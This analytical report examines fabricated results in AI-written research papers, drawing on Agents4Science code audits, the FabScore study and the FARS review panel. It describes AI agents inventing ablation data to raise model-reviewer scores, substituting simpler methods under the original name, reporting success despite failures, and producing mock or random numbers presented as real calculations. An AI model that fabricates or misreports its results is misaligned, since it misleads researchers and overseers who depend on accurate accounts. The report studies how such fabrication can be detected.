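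Miyai and colleagues had seen this happen during development. Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts using comments from built-in model reviewers. When a comment asked for more thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The team told the agent not to make up data and gave it detailed summaries of the real results. The summaries were particularly important, but neither measure solved the problem completely. The team does not say that the system received the conference's reviews, so those reviews may have had nothing to do with the invented error bars. Still, any review process carries this risk if an AI system writes the revision and nobody checks it against the results.

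A high score from a model reviewer did not mean a paper was free of fabrication either. The team also scored its papers with DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review research. Two versions of the LoCoOp paper scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the team chose one that scored 6 because the higher-scoring versions contained more hallucinated numbers and claims.

### An accepted paper that people had corrected

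Trehan and Chopra tried four research ideas with a system of six AI agents and a coding assistant. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to "The Consistency Confound", a paper about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The detector gave a model the same prompt several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on the theory that a jailbreak would produce inconsistent answers. The paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refuse in much the same words each time.

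The human reviewer found the paper technically sound and asked for comparisons with stronger defences. Two of the model reviews included similar requests. The third gave the paper a 6 and included the line "No significant weaknesses identified". The confidence rating was 5 in all three model reviews and 3 in the human review.

The authors had dealt with more serious problems before submission. Some of the system's outputs were degenerate, meaning too uniform or broken to be informative, and some results were not statistically significant. The system flagged neither problem, and its first draft played down the study's limitations. The authors made sure the final paper reported them. One model reviewer then praised the paper's "transparent discussion of limitations", which was largely the work of the human authors.

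The involvement checklist gives little idea of how much this mattered. The authors gave the writing stage a D and described their role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. In a later report, they described two rounds of editing with the coding assistant, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. Both descriptions may be accurate, since deleting an unsupported claim changes only a few words, but a reader could easily take a D to mean that nobody had corrected the paper's claims.

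As with Zochi's ACL paper, this human checking makes the reviews a poor test of whether reviewers catch fabricated results. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit. One of the failed attempts better shows what it takes to catch such a result. It was meant to test a tree-search method, but training took too long, so the coding assistant substituted a simpler method and kept the original name. In a finished paper, this would have been a fabricated result. The system's evaluation agent, which reviewed the experiment's output, noticed the substitution and called the name a "misnomer". In other cases, the system reported success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra trace this to evaluations that relied on the coding assistant's own summaries instead of the raw logs.

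## What the Agents4Science code audits found

Alongside the reviews, the organisers of Agents4Science 2025 published audits of the submitted code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the audits, which are linked from the public table of submissions. Six of them, all on accepted papers, illustrate what an auditor can learn from the code that a reader can't learn from the paper. Six audits are too few to show how common each problem was among the 253 papers reviewed.

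### How the audits worked

Claude Code read each submission's scripts, data files and documentation and compared them with the paper. For at least four of the six submissions, this material included a separate file with the paper's methods and results.

Claude Code seems to have run little or none of the code it audited. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 notes that the program could not run without credentials for a paid service. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 53 describes the code as running without errors, but then recommends running it and adds "expected to work". That code was in a notebook, which stores a program with its earlier output, so the agent probably read the saved results.

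Most of the reports give an overall rating of low, medium, high or critical. The rating combines signs of invented results with bugs, missing files and obstacles to repeating the work, so a high rating is not an accusation of fabrication. The wording also varies. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 gives an overall rating of "medium-high concern" but rates the match between the code and the paper as "high", meaning that they match well.

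### Mock results in an accepted paper

Submission 295, *LLM-Driven Discovery of High-Entropy Catalysts via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lin, Yin and Guo, 2026), received a critical rating. It describes using GPT-4 to design catalysts from high-entropy alloys, which mix around five metals. GPT-4 drew on a database of over 50,000 known materials and proposed more than 250 alloys. According to the paper, the team then checked them with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy. It reports that 82% were stable, meaning their energy was less than 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable combination of competing materials. It also reports that the best alloy had a limiting potential of 0.285 V, a 25% improvement on a standard iridium catalyst.

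The submission's code contains no density functional theory (DFT) calculations, according to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025). Under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration", the main script sets each alloy's formation energy to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. It also randomly picks the energy that determines stability, and a second script does the same with a different range. A third script can write input files for DFT software, but the only calculations it runs use a much simpler model meant for testing. Claude Code found no DFT output files and no code for calculating the reported voltages.

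The 82% is unlikely to have come from these random numbers either. The main script draws the stability value evenly from −0.05 to 0.15 eV and replaces negative values with zero, so about half of the alloys would fall below the 0.05 eV limit. The second script draws from 0 to 0.2 eV, which would put about a quarter below the limit. With 250 alloys, chance could not plausibly raise either figure to 82%. Claude Code wrote at one point that random numbers had generated the paper's results, but the evidence better fits another passage in its report, where it concluded that the results came from some other source, possibly "manual calculation, different code, or fabrication".

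Some of the other warning signs in the report are weak. Claude Code treated voltages with 16 decimal places as probable placeholders, but Python routinely prints that many digits for a genuine calculation. It also inferred that nobody had ever run the main script from the fact that the script loads a necessary library only when someone starts it directly, but that is a normal way to run a script. A program that returns three sample alloys when the user has no GPT-4 access may work properly for a user who has it.

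A mismatch in the DFT settings is more telling. The paper lists a separate correction for each of five metals, but the script that writes the DFT input files does not include them. If the team ran the calculations as described, it must have used other code or added the corrections by hand.

That remains possible. The version of the paper that Lin and colleagues posted in March 2026 points to a public archive and lists its contents, including a folder of DFT results and a script called "dft_validation.py". Neither is among the files that Claude Code reviewed, so it may have had an incomplete or different set. The original DFT outputs could settle the question. Without them, the energies can't be verified, and there are strong grounds to suspect they were invented but no proof. Under Chen and colleagues' broader definition, they would probably count as fabricated.

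### What a reader of the catalyst paper could have noticed

A reader could not have learned about the mock values from the manuscript. The paper describes the DFT calculations in detail, down to the number of atomic layers in each model surface. Its limitations section discusses known weaknesses of DFT, which gives the impression that the team had used it. The authors stated on the conference's checklist that they had validated all the AI-generated alloys with DFT.

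Some of the paper's statistics look wrong even without checking the code, at least in the March 2026 version. That version gives an average improvement of 0.175 V, with a standard error of 0.023 V and a 95% confidence interval of 0.152 to 0.198 V. A 95% interval normally extends about two standard errors either side of the average, but this one extends only one.

The paper also applies two corrections for testing many alloys at once. It reports that all significant results passed the stricter correction (Bonferroni) but only 87% passed the more lenient one (Benjamini–Hochberg). These claims conflict if both corrections used the same significance level, because any result that passes Bonferroni must then also pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Several figures also show how strongly the alloys bind NOH, a fragment containing nitrogen, but the methods section describes calculations for three other fragments,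 none of which contains nitrogen.

A reviewer who noticed these errors would have had good reason to ask where the numbers came from. But the errors could also have arisen when an AI system wrote up genuine calculations. Lin and colleagues explain that a writing agent revised the manuscript until a model reviewer approved it, and that people then made final adjustments, including for scientific accuracy. Claude Code flagged the mock values in its audit even though it had written most of the research code.

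Agents4Science accepted the paper and chose it as one of ten spotlight papers, so both a human expert and the three models had reviewed it. The conference website's summary of the paper repeats the 82% figure. So does the March 2026 version, which came five months after the date on the audit.

### Bugs and missing outputs

Submission 53, rated low, studied group loyalty among 280 AI agents. Claude Code found that the paper's main statistics matched the notebook. The paper also reports a measure of agreement between the people or programs that sorted the agents' written answers into themes, but there was no code for that analysis, so even a paper rated low can contain results that can't be verified.

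The audit also could not establish that the data came from the survey the paper describes. In two of the seven groups, all 40 agents gave the same answer to the final question. Claude Code accepted this partly because the control group showed "realistic variation". But the answers were whole numbers, and the control group's average of 3.975 and reported spread imply that 39 agents answered 4 and one answered 3. Near-identical answers are plausible when every agent runs on the same language model, so they are not a sign of fabrication. Claude Code also cited the variety of the written answers as evidence that the data was real, but an AI system inventing a survey of AI agents would produce much the same text.

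Submission 197, rated medium, tested whether AI agents build better software tools if they follow rules modelled on flocking birds. The code matched the methods in the paper and calculated its results instead of hardcoding them. But the folder labelled as raw data contained only web pages listing the result files. Someone may have saved these pages by mistake. Nobody could trace the paper's figures to an output, but Claude Code judged the code "likely authentic".

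Submission 213, rated high, trained a neural network to choose between investments in office buildings. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on this submission found no hardcoded results but did find a serious bug. When the code tests the trained network, it skips the first two of the network's three layers. Claude Code concluded that the reported results might be wrong.

By the report's own figures, however, the code would probably crash before producing any result. The last layer needs 64 inputs but gets only 14, and the data file contains only 11 of the more than 30 values that the main scripts need. The paper's results must therefore have come from another version of the code or from somewhere else. This is more serious than a bug that distorts the numbers, and running the script would have revealed it quickly. Claude Code suggested that the authors had broken working code with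 last-minute changes and called the research "likely valid". That is a reasonable guess, but the submission also lacks the trained networks and main results that could confirm it.

Missing outputs are weak evidence of invention because honest authors often leave them out too. The files may be large, stored elsewhere or forgotten. An author who invents results can also easily invent a results file to go with them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often outputs are missing from papers with fabrications than from sound ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain fabrications, and that outputs are missing from 80% of those (16) and 60% of the sound ones (48). Then 16 of the 64 papers without outputs, or 25%, would contain fabrications, only slightly more than the original 20%. A script that produces random numbers where the paper describes a calculation is much stronger evidence,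 because it has fewer innocent explanations.

A hardcoded value can be harmless. In submission 157, a study of one person's work with an AI system, a script hardcodes the project's length as 37 days, while the project's records suggest 38. The main totals in the paper match the code's output, and the authors supplied 51 raw logs. More seriously, there is no code for one of the paper's findings, a rate of 17.2% in an analysis of online comments.

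### A false alarm about new models

Submission 284 was *BadScientist*, which studied whether AI-written papers with invented results can fool AI reviewers. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rated it a high concern, partly because its code used GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Claude Code said these models did not exist "as of January 2025" and suggested asking the authors whether the names were typos or internal codenames.

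OpenAI had released all four models by 14 October 2025, the date of the report, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's reviewers. Claude Code had evidently relied on its training data instead of looking the names up. In its audits of submissions 53 and 213, however, it mentioned GPT-4.1-mini and ChatGPT-5 without questioning whether they exist. A web search would have prevented the mistake. Without one, an auditor is most likely to raise this false alarm about papers that use the newest tools.

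The other main complaint was that the submission contained no experimental results. The authors had stored them in an online repository, and a file in the results folder gave the link. Claude Code objected that the contents could change or disappear, which is a fair concern about long-term access but no reason to think the results were invented. It also found no code for calculating the paper's acceptance rates from the individual reviews, which was a real gap. Overall, it thought the code looked legitimate and had probably produced the stored results.

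Submission 197 also lacked outputs and required paid access to a language model, yet it received only a medium rating. The mistake about model names may explain the difference, but the agent could also rate similar problems inconsistently across audits.

### Whether the audits affected acceptance

The conference accepted all six papers, whatever their rating.

| Submission | Audit rating | Raw results in the submission? | Conference decision |
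|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Low | Yes | Accepted |
| 197 | Medium | No | Accepted |
| 157 | Medium-high | Yes, for the main analysis | Accepted |
| 213 | High | Not for the main experiments | Accepted |
| 284 | High | No, linked online | Best paper award |
| 295 | Critical | No DFT outputs | Accepted as a spotlight |

The audits probably came too late to influence these decisions. Agents4Science had announced that it would release decisions on 5 October 2025, and the audit reports on submissions 284 and 295 are dated nine days later. Bianchi and colleagues write that the organisers based their decisions on the model and human reviews. Their paper also describes the automatic checks for invented references and hidden instructions, but does not mention code audits.

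The audit reports' dates are not entirely reliable. The reports on submissions 157 and 197 are dated 2024, before the conference had received any papers, and the report on 157 cites project records from July and August 2025. Trehan and Chopra's team also said their accepted paper, "The Consistency Confound", had passed a code audit. There may have been an earlier round of audits, or the team may have seen the result after the decision. Either way, submission 295 kept its place among the spotlight papers despite the critical rating.

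Several reports include suggested questions for the authors. For submission 295, Claude Code suggested asking for the DFT output files, records of GPT-4 use and the code's change history. These could have helped distinguish an incomplete upload from an invented result, but there was no rebuttal stage, so authors had no formal way to supply them.

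## How many fabricated results the Agents4Science reviews missed

Measuring how often reviewers overlook fabricated results requires checking many papers in the same way, and six code audits are too few. Chen and colleagues built FabScore, a tool that checks each reported number in a paper separately, and ran it on 54 Agents4Science submissions. They found 1,027 fabricated results, then looked for criticism of those results in the reviews that AI models wrote for the conference. The reviews had questioned 142 of the 1,027 results, or 13.8%.

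### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore gives a coding agent the paper and its code. The agent first lists the paper's claims, counting each number in the results tables and in the text of the results section as one claim, and each figure as another. A table with ten rows and five columns of results therefore yields 50 claims. A number that appears in both a table and the text counts once. The agent skips captions, settings such as the number of training rounds, and descriptions without a number, such as "near-perfect".

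Next, the agent reads the code and stored files without running anything. This is enough to settle some claims, for instance when a log contains a different value from the paper. For each remaining claim, the agent runs the smallest part of the program that could test it. If a results file is missing, the agent must try to regenerate it with the submission's own scripts before giving up. A finished image of a graph does not verify a figure, because it could come from another experiment, so the agent has to find the data behind the graph or produce it again.

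Finally, each claim gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored outputs or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produces |
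| No code files | The submission has no code relevant to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide |

A claim that gets either of the last two verdicts counts as unverifiable. If a claim has several faults, it gets the label for whichever comes first in the order data, experiment, result.

FabScore's agent can report fabrication only when visible code or output contradicts the paper, so missing code alone never counts. This makes FabScore more cautious than the organisers' audits, whose ratings mixed missing files with signs of invention. Its instructions are broad in other ways, though. Under them, experiment fabrication includes a script that crashes because of a basic defect and a default output folder that mixes up different runs.

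The same goes for a model name that has never existed in its stated source. Under this rule, an auditor can mistake a real model for a fabricated one, as Claude Code did with GPT-5 when it audited *BadScientist*. Such mistakes can't have affected the totals much, because unavailable models and datasets account for only 3.8% of experiment fabrications across all 144 papers in the study.

### How far to trust the flags

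Six people with experience in AI research checked the fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 papers, ten of them from Agents4Science. Two experts judged each flag independently and then agreed on a verdict. When FabScore used Claude Code as its agent, they confirmed 142 of 144 flags, a precision of 98.6%. The experts could see FabScore's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. Still, most flags rest on a specific line of code or log entry, which an expert can check directly.

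They agreed less often about the type of fabrication. Claude Code had labeled 119 of the 142 confirmed cases correctly (83.8%). Its usual mistake was to report only that a number conflicted with a log when the experiment itself was also wrong.

FabScore's recall is unknown, but a comparison of two agents gives some indication of it. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on the same 30 papers with both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex flagged 337 claims, and the experts confirmed 270 of them as fabricated, almost twice as many as the 142 confirmed for Claude Code. Codex's precision was lower, at 80.1%, mainly because it often called a claim fabricated when the evidence was merely insufficient. If the two agents worked from similar lists of claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications that the experts would have confirmed, and its recall was at most 53% (142 of 270).

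Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they wanted few false accusations. That was sensible, but it means the rates below are probably too low under the study's own definition.

### Fabrications in accepted and rejected papers

The 54 submissions include all 27 accepted papers with available code. Chen and colleagues added 27 rejected papers with code for balance, but give no details of how they picked the rejected ones.

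| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 27 | 27 |
| Papers with at least one fabrication | 16 (59.3%) | 22 (81.5%) |
| Claims | 2,438 | 1,387 |
| Claims verified | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Claims fabricated | 11.7% | 53.6% |
| Claims unverifiable | 68.5% | 16.5% |

The share of claims that were fabricated was more than four times as high in the rejected papers as in the accepted ones, so the conference appears to have done much better than chance at keeping fabrications out.

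Much of that gap comes from the last row. FabScore could not settle over two thirds of the claims in accepted papers, compared with a sixth in rejected ones, so it had less opportunity to find fabrication in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, which is a much smaller difference but still a clear one. The organisers' audits may explain why accepted papers were hard to check, as several of those submissions lacked raw outputs or the code for an important analysis.

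The difference between 16 and 22 papers could also be due to chance. If fabrication were unrelated to acceptance, about one in seven samples of this size would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The data weakly support the negative correlation that Chen and colleagues see between fabrication and acceptance, but 54 papers are too few to establish it.

The paper-level rates also treat very different faults alike. A paper with one wrong number among 90 counts the same as one whose whole evaluation was invented. Hardcoded or simulated values account for less than half of the experiment fabrications across the 144 papers. Wrong formulas account for 24.0%, and steps that the code skips or carries out differently for 18.8%. These shares should describe the conference fairly well, because its papers supplied 883 of the 1,174 cases. Many people would call a wrong formula an error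 and reserve "fabrication" for invented values. Chen and colleagues don't report how many papers would remain if only hardcoded, simulated or mock values counted, so there are no figures comparable to the 59.3% and 81.5% under that narrower definition.

### Submissions 307 and 220

Both of the conference papers that Chen and colleagues describe in detail would count as fabricated under almost any definition.

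Submission 307, which the conference rejected, uses a dynamic graph neural network to detect anomalies in networks that change over time. It reports a 15–30% relative improvement over existing models on real datasets in F1-score, a measure that combines precision and recall. The code doesn't compare the models on any real dataset. Instead, it has F1-scores typed in by hand, including a row of four values labelled "Our Method", and a comment that it is creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

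This claim is labelled data fabrication because the paper describes real data but the code generates fake data. The typed-in scores would also qualify as experiment fabrication, but the data label takes priority. The comment resembles the one in the catalyst paper's code ("Mock DFT results for demonstration"). In both cases, the coding agent may have written a placeholder and labelled it honestly, and the warning was then left out of the manuscript.

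Submission 220 presents BiCA, a method for training an AI agent and a human partner to adapt to each other. The paper reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, where success means reaching the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script produces a plausible average and spread by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, and it never counts successes.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) reports the same 85.5% for a method of the same name and is almost certainly a version of this submission. A reader without the code would have found nothing wrong by checking its arithmetic. The main comparison, 85.5% against 70.3% for the baseline, matches the stated improvement of 21.6%. Another table gives five more improvements, from 101% to 332%, and all five agree with the figures beside them to within a percentage point.

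The ablation section, which compares variants of the method, is more revealing because the best variant succeeds only 15.6% of the time. A careful reviewer would ask why every variant did so much worse than the method in the main table. Shorter training or a harder test could explain the gap, but it is also possible that only the low numbers came from real training runs. The limitations section discloses that the "human" partners were simulated, so a reader might assume it covers everything artificial in the study, but it does not mention that the success rates were simulated too.

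Simpler checks can miss fabrications like these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for each reported number in the result files. It ignores numbers in the code and in written notes, because neither is evidence that an experiment produced them. It also tests decoy values to estimate how easily a match could arise by chance. Because the checker uses no language model, its verdicts are exactly repeatable, whereas FabScore's depend on which agent does the work. But if the BiCA script had saved its simulated success rate to a results file, the checker could have found the number there without revealing that it was simulated.

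*VeriLoop* (2026), which cites FabScore's figures as a reason for stricter checks, searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as a fixed list of numbers assigned to a performance measure, as in submission 307, or random data that the program generates when the real data is missing. This search takes little compute because it doesn't use a language model or run the program. However, a single base rate with noise added, as in submission 220, might not match either pattern.

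### What the model reviews questioned

To measure coverage, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the text of the model reviews and the list of fabricated claims for the 38 papers with fabrications. A claim counted as caught only if a review both mentioned and criticised it, for example as inconsistent, unsupported or wrong. The counts in the third column are calculated from their published percentages.

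| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Questioned in a model review | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

Low coverage of experiment fabrications is to be expected from reviewers who read only the manuscript. If a script outputs an invented success rate, the same number can appear in the abstract, the table and the conclusion, leaving no inconsistency for a reviewer to notice. When an agent miscopies a real result, the correct value may still appear elsewhere in the paper, where a reviewer can notice the conflict. This may be why coverage was higher for result fabrications. The 51.9% coverage for data fabrications is the least reliable figure, because the 27 claims could easily come from a handful of papers.

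The reasons given in the reviews fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues sorted the 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim by the kind of problem they raised. Of these, 31 (63.3%) cited a contradiction within the paper, and only two (4.1%) cited a mismatch between paper and code. The other 16 objected to implausible mathematics or missing quantitative evidence.

Reviewers questioned 13.8% of the fabricated results, but the share they suspected of being fabricated must be lower. A reviewer who points out that the text and a table disagree may well assume a typing error. Nobody has measured how many fabrications the reviewers suspected.

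The figure may overstate how much the reviewers missed. If a review said that a paper's whole evaluation looked simulated but didn't mention any particular number, then under a strict reading of the rule, it would get no credit for the dozens of fabricated claims in that evaluation. Chen and colleagues had people check FabScore's flags but report no such check of the model that judged the reviews, so it is unclear how that model handled such general criticism.

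Counting by claim also gives the most weight to the papers with the most fabricated claims. The 38 papers averaged 27 fabricated claims each, and one faulty component can spoil a whole table. Suppose one paper has 100 fabricated claims, all from a single hardcoded function, and the reviewers question none of them. Another paper has five, and the reviewers question all five. Coverage is then 5 of 105, or under 5%, although the reviewers raised a relevant doubt about one of the two papers. The share of papers questioned matters more to an organiser deciding which papers to investigate, since one well-founded doubt is enough to justify asking for the code.

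Chen and colleagues don't report how many papers had at least one fabricated claim questioned, but their numbers imply a rough minimum. Each paper had three model reviews, so the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim must come from at least 17 of the 38 papers, or about 45%. This assumes the 49 are whole reviews, as the study describes them. The instructions for sorting them refer to pieces of "evidence", and if the 49 are separate passages, they could come from fewer papers.

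The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate, because nobody counted how often the reviews criticised claims that FabScore had verified. If the reviews also questioned about 14% of those claims, their criticism would not help identify fabricated results. If they questioned only 1%, a criticised result would be much more likely to be fabricated than an uncriticised one, though the reviews would still miss most fabrications.

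### What the reviewers could see

The model reviewers probably had no access to the submitted code. Bianchi and colleagues say the models scored each submission by the NeurIPS guidelines, but don't mention giving the models code. The Agents4Science website lists the code audits in a separate column from the reviewers' scores. The two reviews that compared paper and code may have used an excerpt printed in the manuscript, since their category covers comparisons with "a provided code snippet".

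FabScore could read the code, open the logs and run the program, while the reviewers seem to have had only the paper. It also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the three that reviewed for the conference. The low coverage of 13.8% is therefore good evidence that this kind of review misses most fabrications, but it can't show that the models would have missed them if they had been given the code. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion when they recommend FabScore as a complement to model reviewers. The organisers had expected errors to slip through, and in the Agents4Science FAQ they call understanding such failures a key goal and invite readers to point out mistakes.

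The study did not examine the human reviews. Human experts had read the highest-scoring papers, including the accepted ones, so a human expert and three models had reviewed each of the 16 accepted papers with fabrications. Some of those experts may have questioned fabricated numbers but still recommended acceptance. For *FARS*, by contrast, the developers paired expert reviews with an integrity audit based on each paper's artifacts.

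### Acceptance with and without fabrications

One measure of how well review kept fabrications out is how likely a paper with fabrications was to be accepted. Applying the 59.3% rate to all 48 accepted papers and the 81.5% rate to all 205 rejected papers gives a rough estimate.

| | With fabrications | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Rejected | 167 | 38 | 205 |
| Total | 195 | 58 | 253 |
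| Share accepted | 15% | 34% | 19% |

On these figures, a paper without detected fabrications was more than twice as likely to be accepted as a paper with them. But most accepted papers would still contain fabrications, because about three quarters of all submissions did.

The estimate assumes that fabrication is as common in papers without available code as in papers with it, which may be wrong. Authors who know their results are invented have a reason to withhold their code, so fabrication could be more common in papers without it. But some of those papers may be surveys or theoretical work, which have no experiments and little to fabricate.

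Code was unavailable for 21 of the 48 accepted papers. If none of those 21 contained fabrications, the conference would have accepted 9% of papers with fabrications and 46% of those without. If all 21 did, the figures would be 18% and 22%. Even then, the conference would have accepted papers with fabrications slightly less often, provided the estimate for rejected papers is right. That estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from a sample of 27 rejected papers to all 205.

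Undetected fabrications are a bigger threat to the result. FabScore found nothing wrong in 11 of the accepted papers, but it could not verify most of the claims across the accepted papers. If six of those 11 contained a missed fabrication, and the rejected papers had no further cases, the two groups would have the same fabrication rate (22 of 27). The estimated chance of acceptance would then be 19% for papers with or without fabrications.

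Even if the gap is real, reviewers may have been reacting to something other than the fabrications. An AI system that replaces a difficult experiment with random numbers may also write a vaguer paper about a weaker idea, and reviewers could reject it for those reasons. Separating these explanations would require comparing papers of similar quality, some with real results and some with fabricated ones.

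## What human experts found when given the code and logs

The Agents4Science reviewers seem to have worked mostly from the manuscripts. In spring 2026, the company Analemma gave human reviewers access to the code, experiment logs and raw outputs for each paper by its automated research system, FARS, and required them to check the paper's claims against these files. *FARS* analyses 282 of the resulting reviews, one in six of which formally reported an integrity problem.

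### The papers and the panel

FARS started its first public run on 12 February 2026 and wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Analemma released them all, including weak papers and negative results, so nobody had removed the worst cases before review. But FARS does compare the numbers in a manuscript with the stored results while revising it, which should make copying errors rarer than in most AI-written papers.

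Analemma advertised for volunteers on social media and chose 88 of the 583 people who applied. Most were PhD students, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Fifty-five of the 88 delivered reviews. They picked papers that matched their interests, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. As a result, 47 papers got three reviews, 48 got two, 45 got one and 26 got none.

The panel was not fully independent. Analemma was evaluating its own system, and two of the paper's six authors also appear in its list of reviewers. The company advises readers to treat the results as structured expert analysis, not as independent peer review.

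Reviewers disclosed using a language model in 210 of the 282 reviews (74.5%), mostly to polish the wording or summarise. A summary can draw a reviewer's attention to a problem or away from it, so language models may have helped the panel catch some problems and caused it to miss others.

### Eight ways to fail the integrity audit

Reviewers rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. Analemma based the review form on ICLR's, but told reviewers not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a full contribution. It also added an integrity audit, in which reviewers looked for eight kinds of failure and could formally flag a violation.

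| Failure mode | What it covers | Reviews mentioning it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental-design pathologies | Leaked test data, unequal comparisons, suppressed bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistencies | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Language and reasoning pathologies | Empty generalities, confident errors | 31 | 4 |
| Hallucinated methods or baselines | Methods that do not exist, or that differ from the code | 22 | 20 |
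| Fabricated or unverifiable results | Numbers that contradict the logs or have no source | 21 | 16 |
| Hallucinated citations | Sources that do not exist or do not support the claim | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical and logical errors | Proofs with material flaws | 7 | 3 |
| Spurious novelty | Known results presented as new | 5 | 1 |

Reviewers were told to raise a formal flag only for deception or for claims that the artifacts contradict, and to note ordinary weaknesses elsewhere in the review. They raised a flag in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 reviewed papers (27.9%).

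The counts of mentions are less certain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the text of the reviews into the eight categories. It labeled 124 reviews (44.0%) as mentioning at least one failure mode. Analemma does not report checking these labels by hand.

The row for fabricated results also leaves out some results that the actual work does not support. If a paper describes one model but the code runs another, the form lists the problem under hallucinated methods. If a paper mixes numbers from different runs, the problem may count as an internal inconsistency.

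Reviewers seem to have taken the most serious problems seriously, since 16 of the 21 reviews that mention fabricated results carry a flag. The number that formally objected to a fabricated result could be lower than 16, because a flag applies to the whole review. A review that mentions both a doubtful number and an invented reference counts as flagged in both rows, even if only the reference led the reviewer to raise the flag. The last column adds up to 98 across 47 flagged reviews, so the average flagged review mentions about two failure modes.

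### Why low scores and flags go together

Flags were far more common in reviews with low ratings. No reviewer gave any paper an 8 or a 10. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews with a flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

Analemma concludes that integrity violations are concentrated in the system's weakest papers. This is plausible, because an AI system that cannot get an experiment to work may both misreport it and have little of interest to write about. FabScore, which looked for fabrications without regard to the reviewers' opinions, found them more often in rejected Agents4Science papers, which weakly supports the same conclusion.

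Another possibility is that reviewers look less hard at papers they like. Comparing a table with a folder of logs takes time, and someone who finds a paper convincing has less reason to do it. Consistent with this, reviewers' average confidence was 3.46 out of 5 for papers they rated 6, compared with 4.30 for those they rated 0. All 50 reviews with a rating of 6 still found fault with the experiments, but the most common complaints across the panel were about too few datasets and missing ablations, which a reviewer can raise without opening the logs.

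The flag may also have caused the low score. Reviewers filled in the audit and the rating on the same form, and would presumably mark a paper down if they found an invented result. The table could then look much the same even if fabrication were equally common in strong and weak papers and reviewers checked them all equally carefully.

Scores from reviewers who noticed nothing wrong with the flagged papers could help separate these explanations. If those scores were also low, the papers were probably weak anyway. If they were average, the flags probably caused most of the pattern. *FARS* does not include this comparison, but it should be possible because Analemma has released all but six of the reviews.

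At least one flagged paper was among the highest rated in the collection. FA0064, about making language models more efficient on long texts, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one of its three reviewers flagged concerns about its artifacts. Analemma's staff later did a brief integrity check and posted the paper as a preprint with the results unchanged, so the company presumably considered the concerns minor or mistaken.

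The 2.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many good-looking papers contain fabrications. It comes from a single flag in 50 reviews, and a reviewer who had found more problems might not have given the paper a 6.

### How often reviewers flagged the same paper

Reviewers of the same paper should mostly agree about a problem if it is plain to anyone who checks the files, but *FARS* reports agreement only for the overall ratings. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, 28.4% got the same rating from every reviewer, and another 47.4% got ratings one step apart.

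The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers of the same paper agreed on flags. Reviewers raised flags in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. If reviewers had raised the same number of flags at random, about 42 papers would have had at least one. If reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, about 23 would have. The actual figure of 39 is much closer to the number expected by chance.

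Based on the same totals, if flags were equally common in papers with one, two and three reviews, another reviewer of a flagged paper also raised a flag about 25% to 38% of the time. The rate for all reviews was 17%. Agreement on specific problems may have been even lower, because two reviewers who flagged the same paper could have had different problems in mind.

Such low agreement is not unusual. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a web page comparing human and AI reviews, shows that human reviewers of the same paper overlap much less in their criticisms than AI reviewers do. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields judged whether data analyses by AI agents contained major methodological errors. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

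People agree much more when the task is narrower. In their study of misattributed numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two annotators independently label 48 numbers from AI-written papers. The annotators saw each number highlighted in context, along with the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and decided whether the number was traceable, came from the wrong source, could not be found or was not a result. Their agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale. Both annotators were study authors and worked from written rules, so outsiders might agree somewhat less.

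The FARS reviewers had a whole repository and had to decide what to check. Their disagreement may therefore come more from checking different parts of it than from interpreting the same evidence differently. If so, telling reviewers which numbers to trace could help more than just giving them the files.

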